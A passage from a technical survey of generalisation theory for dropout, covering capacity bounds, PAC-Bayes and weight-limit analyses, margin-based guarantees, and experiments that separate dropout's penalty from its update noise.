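The width and the dropout rate both cancel. An exact minimiser is as simple as the simplest equalised network that fits the data, even if the penalty is tiny.

Training rarely finds an exact minimiser, though. If it stops with the objective ε above the minimum, the same argument gives α² ≤ α₀² + rε/λ. With α₀ = 1.5, p = 0.5, a width of 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the limit on α rises from 1.5 to 3.5. At a width of 100,000, it rises to about 32. The factor of r matters in practice because a wide network can have a much larger α while its objective stays close to the minimum.

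These flows are averages over the training examples, while the class F_α uses averages over the data distribution, so a unit could be barely active on the training set but more active on other data. Arora and colleagues suggest estimating the penalty on held-out data, where a simple concentration argument applies because those examples weren't used in training.

### A small penalty does not keep the weights small

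Most capacity bounds for neural networks multiply together the sizes of the weight matrices. A small dropout penalty does not force the weights to be small, so it cannot be combined directly with these bounds. For any K > 1, suppose the inputs are (1/K, t) and (1/K, −t) with equal probability, where t = √(1 − 1/K²), so both have length 1. A ReLU unit with weights w = (K, 0) has activation 1 on both inputs. With an outgoing weight of 1, its penalty is λ however large K is, while w has length K.

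Arora and colleagues prove the same thing with inputs that average to zero. The input is (1, 0) with a small probability δ, and otherwise its first coordinate is slightly negative. A unit with w = (1/√δ, 0) outputs zero when that coordinate is negative, so its mean squared activation is δ·(1/δ) = 1, while its weight vector has length 1/√δ. (Their proof ends by setting δ = C² to make the length at least C, but it should be 1/C².) The weight is large here because the feature is rarely positive, whereas in the first example it is large because the feature is always small.

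Neither case is obviously dangerous, because the unit's output on typical data is modest. A proof that relies on dropout alone has to measure a unit by its output.

### Retentiveness

A ReLU creates a difficulty for this approach. A unit's activation can be small on average even though the sum it receives, v·x, is enormous, provided that the sum is almost always negative. To rule this out, Arora and colleagues assume that the inputs are β-retentive: for every weight vector v,

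average of max(0, v·x)² ≥ β · average of (v·x)².

For any weight vector v, the ReLU keeps at least a fraction β of the mean square of v·x. The largest possible β is ½, because the units with weights v and −v split this mean square between them, so one of them gets at most half. Symmetric inputs reach this value.

The assumption fixes the proof but does not bound the norm of the weights. If the first coordinate in the two-dimensional example can also be −1/K, giving four equally likely inputs, the distribution is symmetric and β is ½. The unit with w = (√2·K, 0) still has mean squared activation 1, and its weight norm, √2·K, still grows without limit as K increases.

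Arora and colleagues call the condition mild and argue that no reasonable training algorithm would learn weights for which the retained fraction is small. However, the condition covers every v, including those that training never reaches, and common kinds of data violate it. Pixel intensities are never negative, so a unit with weight −1 on one pixel and 0 on the rest never activates, even though its input is not always zero. This makes β exactly 0. The same happens if the network has biases represented, as is usual, by a constant input of 1, because a unit with weight −1 on the constant and 0 on the rest never activates.

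### The upper bound

For β-retentive inputs, the Rademacher complexity of the class satisfies

Rad(F_α) ≤ 2α·√(rank/(βn)).

The rank here is the rank of the inputs' second-moment matrix, the average of xxᵀ. It equals the number of independent directions the inputs span, so it is at most the number of input features.

1. Divide each unit's activation by its root-mean-square value aⱼ, and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number. The network computes the same function, but now every unit has typical size 1 and the outgoing weights are ±cⱼ.
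2. The network's correlation with the random signs is a sum of the units' correlations weighted by ±cⱼ. It cannot exceed Σⱼcⱼ ≤ α times the best correlation, in absolute value, that any single unit could achieve. The number of units no longer matters. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2.
3. By retentiveness, a unit with mean squared activation 1 has an average of (v·x)² no larger than 1/β.
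4. A standard lemma allows us to remove the ReLU without lowering the complexity, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Only linear functions with mean square at most 1/β remain.
5. Rescale the inputs so that every direction they occupy has mean square 1. The squared length of a rescaled input is then equal to the rank on average, and a sum of n such inputs with random signs has a typical length of √(n·rank). The best linear function points along this sum, which gives a correlation of √(rank/(βn)).

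The bound depends on the rank rather than on the width or the length of any weight vector. Every direction in which the data vary adds one to the rank, however small the variation. If the inputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, adding imperceptible noise to every coordinate raises the rank from 50 to 784 and makes the bound about four times as large. The proof has to account for directions with little variation because, as the two-dimensional example shows, dropout does not stop a unit from putting huge weights on them.

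### The lower bound

Is the √r in the step from the penalty to α an artefact of the inequality? Arora and colleagues show that it is not, by building linear functions out of ReLU units. Since max(0, t) − max(0, −t) = t, a pair of units with weights w and −w and opposite outgoing weights computes a multiple of w·x. Let r/2 such pairs have outgoing weights 2/r and −2/r. Together they compute exactly w·x, and the sum of their squared flows is

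(r/2)·(4/r²)·(average of (w·x)²) = (2/r)·(average of (w·x)²).

So the class of networks whose squared flows sum to at most s contains every linear function with mean square up to rs/2. The complexity of those linear functions is a constant times √(rs·rank/n), which matches the upper bound of 2√(rs·rank/(βn)) except for a constant and the factor 1/√β. A fixed limit on the penalty therefore allows more capacity in a wider network, and a better proof could not remove the dependence on width or rank for this class. Any large improvement has to come from showing that training stays in a smaller class.

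### The bound in numbers

Arora and colleagues convert the complexity bound into a guarantee for squared loss, with labels between −1 and 1 and the network's output clipped to the same range. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in F_α satisfies

population loss ≤ training loss + 16α‖X‖/(n√β) + 12·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the rescaled inputs, and ‖X‖/n is about √(rank/n).

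Consider telling two kinds of handwritten digit apart, with labels ±1. The MNIST dataset has about 12,000 training examples for a pair of digits, and each image has 784 pixels. By the triangle inequality, the typical size of the network's output is at most the sum of its flows, so a network that fits the labels needs α of at least about 1. With β = ½, the most favourable value, the main term is

16·√(784/(½·12,000)) ≈ 5.8.

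The squared loss of a clipped output can't exceed 4, so the theorem gives no useful bound for this network. Taking α = 1 also understates the bound. If the two classes are equally common, the units with positive outgoing weights must together output at least 1 on half of the examples, and the units with negative weights must do the same on the other half. The flows in each group must then sum to at least √½, so α is at least √2 ≈ 1.41.

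The maximum possible loss is also a lenient threshold, because a model that outputs 0 for every image already has a loss of 1. The table gives the sample sizes at which the guarantee passes each threshold for a network that fits its labels perfectly, with α = 1, rank 784 and δ = 0.05. The second row uses a version of the theorem that covers non-negative data.

| Bound | Main term with 12,000 examples | Examples needed for a guarantee below 4 | Examples needed for a guarantee below 1 |
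|---|---|---|---|
| Retentive inputs, β = ½ | 5.8 | 26,000 | 420,000 |
| Symmetrised inputs | 11.8 | 109,000 | 1.7 million |

With α = 1.41 the figure of 420,000 doubles.

The version for non-negative data exists because β is 0 for raw images, which makes the first row inapplicable to them. Arora and colleagues propose multiplying each training image by a random sign and keeping its label. The new data source is symmetric by construction, so β is ½. The original images make up half of it, and losses are never negative, so the loss on original images is at most twice the loss on the symmetrised ones. Doubling the right-hand side and inserting β = ½ gives

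population loss ≤ 2·(training loss on the symmetrised sample) + 46α‖X‖/n + 24·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The network now has to give the same answer for an image and its negative, which a linear classifier cannot do but a ReLU network can. Arora and colleagues report that this requirement did not hurt performance on MNIST or on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

The lower-bound construction helps show how much of the looseness comes from the proof. For symmetric inputs, the class with α = 1 contains every linear function with typical size up to 0.71. On 12,000 examples with 784 directions, these functions alone have a complexity of about 0.18, so the complexity of the whole class lies between about 0.18 and the upper bound of 0.72. The theorem for squared loss multiplies the complexity by 8. Even with a perfect estimate of the complexity, the main term would therefore be at least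 1.4, which is worse than the loss from always answering 0.

The squared loss accounts for part of that factor. Arora and colleagues also bound the classification error with a constant of 8 instead of 16, but their proof wrongly assumes that the slope of (1 − z)² is at most 2 in magnitude for z between −1 and 1. It reaches 4 at z = −1, so the constant should again be 16. A loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the output moves from undecided to correct gives a tighter bound. With the same complexity bound, its main term is 1.4 on 12,000 examples, and guaranteeing an error below one half would take about 100,000 examples.

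### Non-vacuous bounds from a different quantity

Generalisation bounds for neural networks are often vacuous, meaning that they exceed the largest possible loss, but a close relative of this one does better. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the generalisation gap of networks with one hidden layer using a path norm measured from the starting weights. For each unit, they multiply the size of the outgoing weight by the distance the incoming weights moved during training, then add the products. This plain sum corresponds to α, not to the sum of squares in the dropout penalty. The bound depends on the number of units only through a logarithm, and they prove a lower bound that matches it up to a logarithmic factor.

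They trained networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using 13,007 images scaled to length 1. Their bound on the generalisation gap stayed below 1 at every width, for a loss between 0 and 1. The standard path norm, which measures the weights from zero instead of from their initial values, gave a much larger value.

Lei and Xie's inputs have length 1, so the data contribute a factor of 1/√n to their bound, compared with √(rank/n) in the dropout theorem. At rank 784, the dropout theorem's factor is 28 times larger. However, their bound holds only if the incoming weights have moved a short distance, which a small dropout penalty cannot guarantee. Lei and Xie do not analyse dropout, but their result suggests that the dropout theorem is loose on digit images mainly because it uses no information about the weights beyond the penalty.

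The dropout theorem still predicts that the gap depends on the flows and not on the sizes of individual weights, that it does not depend on the width if α stays fixed, and that halving it takes four times as much data. We can test these predictions even when the constants are too large, and on MNIST a higher dropout rate lowers both α/√n and the measured gap. This agreement is weaker evidence than a tight bound would be, because many other quantities also fall when the dropout rate rises.

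### Squared loss and one hidden layer

The step from a small penalty to a small α depends on squared loss. Under logistic loss, Helmbold and Long's upper bound on the penalty for a single feature also applies to a hidden unit if no other unit has a non-zero outgoing weight. The unit's flow can therefore grow without limit while the penalty stays bounded. A capacity theorem for classifiers trained with logistic loss would need a different argument, or would have to use the training loss to control the flows.

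With several hidden layers, the penalty formula remains exact for squared loss if dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, because the output is still a weighted sum of the masked units. The complexity bound no longer holds, because its proof replaces each hidden unit by a linear function of the input, and a unit in the last layer of a deep network can be a very complicated function. One such unit could output 1 on only the positive training examples, and another on only the negative ones. Together they would fit any balanced set of ±1 labels, including random ones, with α = 1.41. Limiting the flows through the last layer therefore does not limit memorisation in the layers below.

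Path norms extend to deep networks. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves path-norm generalisation bounds for ReLU networks with biases, skip connections and max pooling, and evaluates the sharpest known bounds of this type on residual networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For dropout, the link between its penalty and the path norm is missing once masks or nonlinear layers lie between the hidden units and the output.

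An experiment with Transformers gives some idea of how well the two-layer formula works in deeper networks. *Explicit Dropout* trains a seven-layer image classifier with the penalty of Arora and colleagues added directly to the loss, in place of random masks, at a dropout rate of 0.2. Each result is an average over five runs. When the penalty replaced the masks in the feed-forward layers, accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset was 86.0 per cent, against 85.1 with masks, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, accuracy was 55.4 per cent with the penalty and 59.0 with masks. Applying the penalty to the inputs of the attention layers, where the network multiplies masked quantities together and passes them through a softmax, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 47 and 61 per cent.

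These results are hard to attribute to the formula alone. *Explicit Dropout* gives λ as the square root of p/(1−p), which doubles the penalty at a dropout rate of 0.2 unless tuning its strength made up for the difference. Replacing the masks with a penalty also removes the update noise, so the 3.6-point drop on CIFAR-100 could come from a wrong penalty or the missing noise.

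## Generalisation guarantees that rest on other assumptions

The theorem of Arora and colleagues for ReLU networks assumes nothing about the weights except a small dropout penalty. Other analyses assume more about the data, the weights or the training run, and some obtain faster rates or cover deeper networks. Several of these analyses bound the loss of a randomly masked network, although the full network makes the predictions.

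### Documents from a topic model

*Altitude Training*, by Wager, Fithian, Wang and Liang, covers linear classifiers of documents. It assumes that each document has a label and a topic, and that word counts are independent Poisson variables given the topic. Dropout deletes each occurrence of a word with probability p, so the classifier trains on shortened documents and is tested on whole ones.

Take one topic for which a positive score is the right answer, and suppose that the scores of whole documents on that topic have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Because a Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, deleting words multiplies both the mean and the variance of the score by 1−p. The mean score therefore lies √(1−p)·μ/σ standard deviations above zero for shortened documents and μ/σ above zero for whole ones. In a long document the score is a sum of many small contributions and is roughly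 Gaussian. Gaussian tails shrink roughly like exp(−t²/2), which gives

error on whole documents ≈ (error on shortened documents)^(1/(1−p)).

With μ/σ = 2.5 and p = 0.5, the classifier is wrong on 3.9 per cent of half-length documents and 0.6 per cent of whole ones. (Squaring 3.9 per cent gives 0.15 per cent, so the approximation is rough. The theorem absorbs the difference into constants and logarithms.)

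The theorem bounds the excess risk, which is the test error of the trained classifier minus that of the best classifier in the class. For linear classifiers with d features, standard theory gives an excess risk of order √(d/n). With dropout it becomes

(d/n)^(1/(2(1−p))) + 1/√ℓ,

where ℓ is the average document length. With 100 examples per feature and p = 0.5, the first term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants, which get worse as p approaches 1. The theorem also needs three conditions:

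- No few words may carry most of the weight.
- There must be a finite number of topics, each reasonably common and informative about the label.
- Some linear classifier must do almost as well on shortened documents as a rule that knows the topic.

More training data does not reduce the 1/√ℓ term, which is the error of the Gaussian approximation. The constant in the proof is at most 4, so for 1,000-word documents and equal weights the term could be as large as 4/√1000 ≈ 0.13. Guaranteeing that it is below one percentage point would take documents of more than 160,000 words.

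Dropout can also introduce bias, because the theorem compares the trained classifier with the best linear classifier for shortened documents, which may not be the best for full ones. If all topics have the same expected document length, deleting words changes the probability of any given set of word counts by the same factor for every topic, so the ideal classifier is the same for shortened and full documents. But a linear classifier only approximates the ideal boundary, and the best linear approximation can differ between shortened and full documents.

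The experiments show this trade-off. On a film-review task with 1,200 training reviews and 50,922 features, logistic regression with a higher dropout rate improved faster at first and then levelled off. On a larger task with 25,000 training reviews, the learning curves had not yet crossed.

### PAC-Bayes and random classifiers

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") applies to a classifier that draws its weights at random from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Before seeing any data, the analyst fixes another distribution P, called the prior. Training may then choose any Q, and the bound charges for its distance from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q, P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, uses the following version. For losses between 0 and 1 and any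 constant c > ½ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

population loss ≤ [training loss + (c/n)·(KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2c)).

For dropout, Q sets each weight to zero with probability p and otherwise adds standard Gaussian noise to its trained value θᵢ. The prior does the same with every θᵢ equal to zero. Each mask is equally likely under Q and P, so the masks cancel in the ratio. A dropped weight then contributes nothing to the divergence and a kept one contributes ½θᵢ², so

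KL(Q, P) = (1−p) · ½ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The keep probability p multiplies the bound's complexity term. With n = 10,000, Σθᵢ² = 1,000, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, the part of the bound that does not involve the training loss falls from 0.10 without dropout to 0.05 at p = 0.5.

The comparison holds the θᵢ fixed, and McAllester does not scale up the kept weights. Keeping the average weights at w requires θ = w/(1−p), which makes the divergence Σwᵢ²/(2(1−p)). At p = 0.5, this is twice the value without dropout. The training loss in the bound also includes the masks and the noise, so it tends to rise with p, and the guarantee does not extend to the full network.

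The standard PAC-Bayes theorem requires a prior that does not depend on the training data. *A Combinatorial Theory of Dropout* (2025) states a PAC-Bayes bound in which the posterior Q and the prior P are both distributions over masks of a single weight vector. With a uniform prior and p = 0.5, Q and P are identical, so the divergence is zero whatever the weights are. If those are the trained weights, the functions under the prior depend on the training set, and the standard theorem does not apply. If it did, it would guarantee good predictions even from a network that had memorised random labels.

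### Limits on the weights

Another group of papers bounds the Rademacher complexity of networks whose weights stay within fixed limits. In *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) introduced a variant of dropout that drops individual weights, and derived a bound for both methods. In *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Gao and Zhou (2014) describe the reduction in that bound as proportional to 1−p, and obtain a reduction of their own that compounds with depth.

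Gao and Zhou assume that each input has length at most X, that each first-layer unit has a weight vector of length at most B₀, and that the absolute incoming weights of any unit in a later layer j sum to at most Bⱼ. For a ReLU network with k hidden layers and dropout on the inputs and all hidden units, they state

Rad ≤ (1−p)^((k+1)/2) · X·B₀·B₁⋯Bₖ / √n.

The limits on the later layers let the proof replace the whole network with its best single path. An example affects that path only if the masks keep all k hidden units on it, and the input mask removes a fraction p of the input's squared length on average. Together the masks multiply the total squared length by (1−p)^(k+1). The bound takes the square root, so its factor is (1−p)^((k+1)/2), which is 1/8 at p = 0.5 with five hidden layers.

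This reduction depends on leaving the kept units unscaled. Scaling them by 1/(1−p) in every masked layer multiplies the output of a ReLU network by (1−p)^−(k+1), so the factor in the bound becomes (1−p)^(−(k+1)/2), an eightfold increase in the same example. Much of the "exponential reduction" therefore comes from the smaller outputs of unscaled masked networks.

The conclusion that width does not matter is also wrong for the masked class. The proof replaces the best unit in each layer with the first one, but every unit has its own masks. With about 2ⁿ hidden units and p = 0.5, some unit would probably survive on almost exactly the examples whose random sign is +1. Putting all the outgoing weight on that unit would fit the signs at any sample size, so a correct bound must grow with width, at least slowly.

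Zhai and Wang (2018), in *Adaptive Dropout with Rademacher Complexity Regularization*, allow each unit its own dropout rate and bound the complexity of the network's output averaged over masks. If all r units in a layer share the rate p, the layer contributes a factor of ((1−p)r)^(1/q), where q depends on how the incoming weights are limited:

- A limit on the largest weight gives q = 1, and the factor is the expected number of surviving units.
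- A limit on the length of the weight vector gives q = 2.
- A limit on the sum of absolute weights makes 1/q zero, and the dropout rate has no effect.

Scaling the kept units changes the dropout rate's factor in the bound to (1−p)^(1/q − 1), which is never below 1. Zhai and Wang add the bound to the training loss as a penalty and learn the rates during training. On handwritten digits, this gave central pixels much higher keep probabilities than pixels near the border. *LocalDrop* (2021) similarly derives a penalty on weights and dropout rates from a bound on local Rademacher complexity.

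Arora and colleagues object that dropout alone does not enforce any of these limits, as shown by their ReLU unit with a small penalty and huge weights. They conclude that these analyses "fail to capture the practice". The objection is weaker when training also limits the weights, and Srivastava and colleagues found it especially useful to cap the length of each unit's incoming weight vector when using dropout. If a unit has r inputs and a cap of B, its absolute weights sum to at most B√r, so the bound of Gao and Zhou would apply, but each later layer would add a factor of √r. The cap would then provide the guarantee, and dropout would contribute only the disputed factor.

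### Bounding the population loss by the dropout objective

In *Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2018) bound the gap between the full network's population loss and the dropout objective. Because that objective already includes the penalty, they don't need to limit the weights. Their main theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and bounded outputs, under squared loss.

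The proof uses an *offset* Rademacher complexity, which subtracts a multiple of the output's variance under the masks from the agreement with random signs. Suppose a function has agreement g and variance v. Scaling it by s gives an agreement of sg and a penalty of s²v, and the largest difference between them, over all s, is g²/(4v). Since g typically shrinks like 1/√n, the offset complexity shrinks like 1/n. Large functions have large variance and therefore a large penalty, so the proof doesn't need a separate limit on the weights.

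The argument requires the masked output to average to the clean output, and with ordinary dropout this fails once there is a ReLU above a mask. Mou and colleagues therefore propose "truthful" dropout, in which each layer computes its activations with and without masks and then, with probability ½, reflects the masked value about the clean one. In their experiments it performed about as well as ordinary dropout. The test error of a fully connected network on MNIST was 1.60 per cent with truthful dropout, 1.53 with ordinary dropout and 1.78 without dropout. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the error was 8.20 per cent with truthful dropout, 8.39 with ordinary dropout and 9.86 without dropout.

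The final theorem, however, uses an idealised expression in place of the variance. This expression includes units the ReLU has switched off and contains no dropout rate, so the theorem does not show how the guarantee depends on p. If the variance were proportional to λ, as it is with a single masked layer, the formula g²/(4v) would suggest a main term proportional to 1/λ.

Arora and colleagues point out that this result does not bound the generalisation gap. The theorem amounts to

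population loss ≤ training loss + dropout penalty + terms that shrink with n.

The penalty does not shrink as the dataset grows. If it is 0.1 at p = 0.5, the resulting bound on the gap never falls below 0.1. Reducing the penalty to 0.01 with the same weights requires λ = 0.1, or a dropout rate of about 0.09. The bound can shrink like 1/√n only if the dropout rate does too, but practitioners often leave the rate at 0.5.

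This is a fair objection to the theorem as a bound on the gap, but a small dropout objective would still guarantee a small population loss. The leftover penalty can be tiny in a wide network. If flows totalling 1.41 are spread evenly over 1,000 units, the penalty at p = 0.5 is only 0.002. However, the main term can be as large as the number of weights divided by the number of examples, up to constants. With 784 inputs, 1,000 units and 12,000 examples, that ratio is about 65. The main term can be smaller when the inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

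### Very wide classifiers with a margin

Mianjy and Arora (2020), in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*, proved a guarantee for logistic loss by analysing the training run. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The output weights are fixed random signs, and the hidden weights start at random Gaussian values. Training takes one dropout step on each of T examples and caps the length of each unit's weight vector, although the cap rarely has any effect.

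Training uses each example only once, and the loss on it is computed before it affects the weights. That loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the masked network's population loss at that step, so the proof does not need a capacity measure. It does require the network to be wide enough that the weights stay close to their starting values.

The data must also satisfy a margin assumption. Suppose each unit with starting weights z moves in a direction ψ(z) of length at most 1. For some choice of ψ, almost every example (x, y) must satisfy

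average over z and masks of y·b·(ψ(z)·x)·[z·x ≥ 0] ≥ γ,

where b is 1 if the mask keeps the unit and 0 otherwise, and the bracket is 1 if the unit is active at the start. In other words, small coordinated changes to an infinitely wide network must be enough to classify almost every example correctly by a margin of γ. Under this assumption, the full network's expected error rate, averaged over the training steps, is of order 1/(γ²T) up to logarithms. The width must be at least of order 1/γ⁸, again up to logarithms.

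The bounds depend on the dropout rate p through the margin γ. The mask is independent of z, so γ equals 1−p times the margin γ₀ that the data would allow without dropout. For given data, the error bound therefore grows like 1/(1−p)² and the required width like 1/(1−p)⁸, so moving from no dropout to p = 0.5 multiplies them by about 4 and 256, respectively. Mianjy and Arora describe the bounds as independent of the dropout rate because an assumption that holds at one rate also holds with the same γ at every lower rate.

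The theorem's numbers are far from practical. With γ = 0.1, 784 inputs, 60,000 examples and the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the required width is above 10¹⁵ and the bound on the error rate is about 100. The theorem shows that dropout does not stop a very wide network from learning, but it does not show any advantage over training without dropout. A companion theorem gives a similar rate for the masked subnetworks, which have about (1−p)m active units each, so some much narrower network also classifies well.

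Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, also analyse training that uses a fresh example at every step, but they calculate the generalisation error exactly instead of bounding it. For two-layer networks in the limit of very high dimension, they find that the best dropout rate rises with the noise in the data. Because no example repeats, their calculation does not address overfitting to a fixed training set.

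### The guarantees compared

In the table, d is the number of features, ℓ the document length and k the number of hidden layers.

| Analysis | Main assumption | Quantity bounded | Effect of the dropout rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Altitude Training* | Poisson topic model, balanced weights | Excess risk of a linear classifier | d/n raised to the power 1/(2(1−p)) | The 1/√ℓ term and the bias remain with unlimited data |
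| McAllester | Bounded loss, rate fixed in advance | Population loss of a random, noisy classifier | Complexity term × (1−p) | Does not cover the full network |
| Wan and colleagues | Limits on the weights | Generalisation error with dropout or DropConnect | Complexity × (1−p) | Dropout does not enforce the limits |
| Gao and Zhou | Limits on the weights and inputs | Gap of the masked network | Complexity × (1−p)^((k+1)/2) | Scaling the kept units reverses the effect |
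| Zhai and Wang | Limits on the weights | Complexity of the mask-averaged network | (1−p)^(1/q) per layer | Scaling the kept units removes or reverses the effect |
| Mou and colleagues | Squared loss, bounded and unbiased outputs | Population loss minus dropout objective | Absent from the final theorem | The penalty does not shrink with more data |
| Mianjy and Arora | Margin γ, extreme width, one pass over the data | Error rate averaged over training steps | Bound grows like 1/(1−p)² for given data | Uninformative at realistic sizes |

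## The penalty and the update noise in deep networks

The exact dropout penalties require squared loss and a linear path from the masked units to the output. Practitioners usually meet neither condition, because they mask several layers of a deep network and train it with cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct class. Wei and colleagues extended the quadratic approximation of Wager and colleagues to this setting and ran experiments that separate the penalty from the update noise.

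### Expanding the loss around each hidden layer

For one training example and one masked layer, let hⱼ be the activation of unit j. The rest of the network is a function that maps these activations to a score for each class c. A scaled mask changes hⱼ to hⱼ + δⱼ, where δⱼ has mean zero and variance λhⱼ².

1. Expand the loss to second order in the changes. There is a linear part, Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ, where gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to hⱼ. There is also a quadratic part, ½ Σⱼₖ Kⱼₖδⱼδₖ, where K holds the second derivatives.
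2. Average over masks. The linear part vanishes. The coin flips are independent, so δⱼδₖ also averages to zero for any two different units. This leaves ½λ Σⱼ hⱼ²Kⱼⱼ.
3. Split Kⱼⱼ with the chain rule. Let J be the Jacobian of the output, whose entry J(c, j) is the derivative of score c with respect to hⱼ. Let H be the loss Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. Then Kⱼⱼ is (JᵀHJ)ⱼⱼ plus a remainder, which sums over the classes the derivative of the loss with respect to score c times the second derivative of score c with respect to hⱼ.
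4. Keep (JᵀHJ)ⱼⱼ, which is never negative when the loss is convex in the scores, and drop the remainder.
5. Add up the masked layers. Masks in different layers are independent, so the products of changes in different layers average to zero.

The result, averaged over the training examples, is

**R ≈ ½ λ · Σ over layers · Σⱼ hⱼ² (JᵀHJ)ⱼⱼ.**

Wei and colleagues write the dropout rate as q and print the factor as q/(q−1), which is negative for every rate between 0 and 1. The correct factor is q/(1−q), which is λ. They leave this factor and the ½ out of the penalty, then multiply the penalty by a coefficient in the experiments, 2/3 at a dropout rate of 0.4 and 0.11 at a rate of 0.1. Both coefficients equal λ rather than λ/2, so their experiments appear to have used twice the penalty strength that the expansion gives.

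For cross-entropy, working out the Hessian shows that unit j's share of the penalty is ½λ times the variance of a(c) = hⱼJ(c, j), where the class c is drawn from the model's own predictions. Here a(c) is roughly how much unit j contributes to the score of class c. Suppose a language model gives "bank" a probability of 0.5 as the next word, "shore" 0.49, and every other word a tiny probability. A unit that adds 1 to the score of "bank" alone has a variance of 0.25. A unit that adds 1 to the score of a word with probability 0.0001 has a variance of about 0.0001. A unit that adds 1 to every score adds nothing to the penalty, because it doesn't change the predictions.

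In logistic regression, the masked layer is the input, the only score is z = x·β, the Jacobian is β and the Hessian is π(1−π). The formula becomes ½λ π(1−π) Σⱼ xⱼ²βⱼ² for each example, the penalty Wager and colleagues derived. The remainder in step 3 is zero because the score is linear in the features. With squared loss and masks just below a linear output, the Hessian is 2 and the formula gives λ Σⱼ(uⱼhⱼ)², the exact variance of the output under the masks.

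### Where the expansion is unsafe

The remainder dropped in step 4 resembles the residual term in Bishop's analysis of noisy inputs. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for the others. The remainder therefore depends on the label, and it shrinks as the model fits its training examples. The true penalty in a deep network depends on the labels and can be negative, but dropping the remainder removes both properties.

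In a ReLU network the scores are piecewise linear in the activations, so the remainder is zero almost everywhere and can be dropped. But the expansion uses derivatives only at the clean activations, so it can be inaccurate when a mask moves a unit across its threshold. Suppose the output is a single ReLU unit with two masked inputs, the dropout rate is 0.5 and the loss is the squared error against a target y.

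| Contributions of the two inputs | Output without masks | Exact penalty | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 1 | 4 − y | 5 |
| 1 and −2 | 0 | 1 − y | 0 |

In the first row the approximate penalty is 5 for every target, while the exact penalty is −4 when the target is 8. In the second row the unit is off and all its derivatives are zero, so the approximate penalty is zero, even though the unit switches on whenever a mask removes only the second input.

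Another worry is that a Taylor expansion assumes small changes, while removing a unit changes its activation by 100 per cent. Wei and colleagues answer that the next layer's weighted sum may still change little. If 100 units each contribute 1 to a sum and p is 0.5, the sum has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. They note that this requires the weights and activations to have matching signs. If 50 of the units contribute 1 and 50 contribute −1, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is still 10, so the noise is much larger than the signal. A few dominant units or a high dropout rate cause the same problem. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation in the first example is 30.

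The approximate penalty can also be misleading for confident predictions under cross-entropy. The Hessian is nearly zero for these predictions, as in the single-feature logistic model, so the penalty is nearly zero even when removing one unit would change the answer.

Finally, adding up the layers' separate contributions leaves out the joint effect of their masks. In the deep linear networks of Mianjy and Arora, the exact multiplier for k hidden layers of d units is (1 + λ/d)ᵏ − 1, while the sum over layers is only kλ/d. For ten layers of 100 units, the exact multiplier is 0.105 and the sum is 0.100 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 they are 1.37 and 0.90.

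Wei and colleagues measured the approximation's error on a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They trained it on Penn Treebank, a corpus of about 890,000 words and symbols, with half the units in its hidden layers dropped. The average dropout penalty over the training set was 0.053, and the approximation fell short by 0.009, so it captured 83 per cent of the penalty. This is reassuring for language models of that kind at that dropout rate, although errors of opposite sign on different examples could cancel in the average.

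### Averaging several masks per step

The dropout objective D is an average over all masks, but ordinary training samples one mask per example at each step. To test what happens when training follows D more closely, Wei and colleagues sampled k masks for each example, averaged the k losses and took one gradient step on the average. The expected gradient is the same for every k, so the objective and the penalty don't change, but the covariance of the update noise falls by a factor of k.

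Results got worse as k grew, although they should not depend on k if the penalty were dropout's only effect. On Penn Treebank, the best validation perplexity was 73.76 with one mask, 83.82 with eight and 89.12 with 32. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 100 words.

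To test whether using more masks hurts because it reduces the noise, Wei and colleagues put the noise back. They drew two extra masks, took the difference between their gradients, multiplied it by √(½(1 − 1/k)) and added it to the update. This difference averages to zero, so it does not change the objective. Suppose the gradient for one mask has a variance of 8. Averaging the gradients for four masks lowers the variance to 2. The difference between two independent gradients has a variance of 16, and after scaling by ½ · ¾ it contributes 6, restoring the total to 8. With this correction, training with four masks matched ordinary dropout on Penn Treebank and on WikiText-2, a corpus of about 2.1 million words and symbols from Wikipedia.

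This is strong evidence that the noise itself regularises, because the corrected and uncorrected runs share an objective and differ only in random fluctuations that average to zero. It is weaker evidence of how much the noise helps, because the comparison uses a single dropout rate, 0.4. A run with 32 masks might have recovered part of the lost performance with a higher dropout rate or a different learning rate.

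Wei and colleagues also derived a formula for the update noise. It is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the linear part Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ from step 1 of the expansion, summed over the masked layers. This part averages to zero, so it does not appear in the penalty, but it pushes the weights in a random direction at each step. They do not explain why these pushes improve generalisation. They cite earlier heuristic arguments that noisy training drifts towards solutions where the noise is small, and leave a more precise account to later work.

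### Replacing dropout altogether

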